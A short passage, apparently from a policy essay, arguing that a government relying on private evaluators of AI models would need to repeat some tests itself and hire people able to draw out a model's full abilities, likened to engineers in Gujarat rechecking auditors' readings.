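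A government would therefore have to repeat some of the tests itself, perhaps one in five, as the engineers in Gujarat did with the auditors' readings. It would need a few people who can draw out a model's full abilities and notice when someone else has not. Many such people have worked for a developer, and the government would still have to decide whether to hire them, even if it left most testing to private evaluators.
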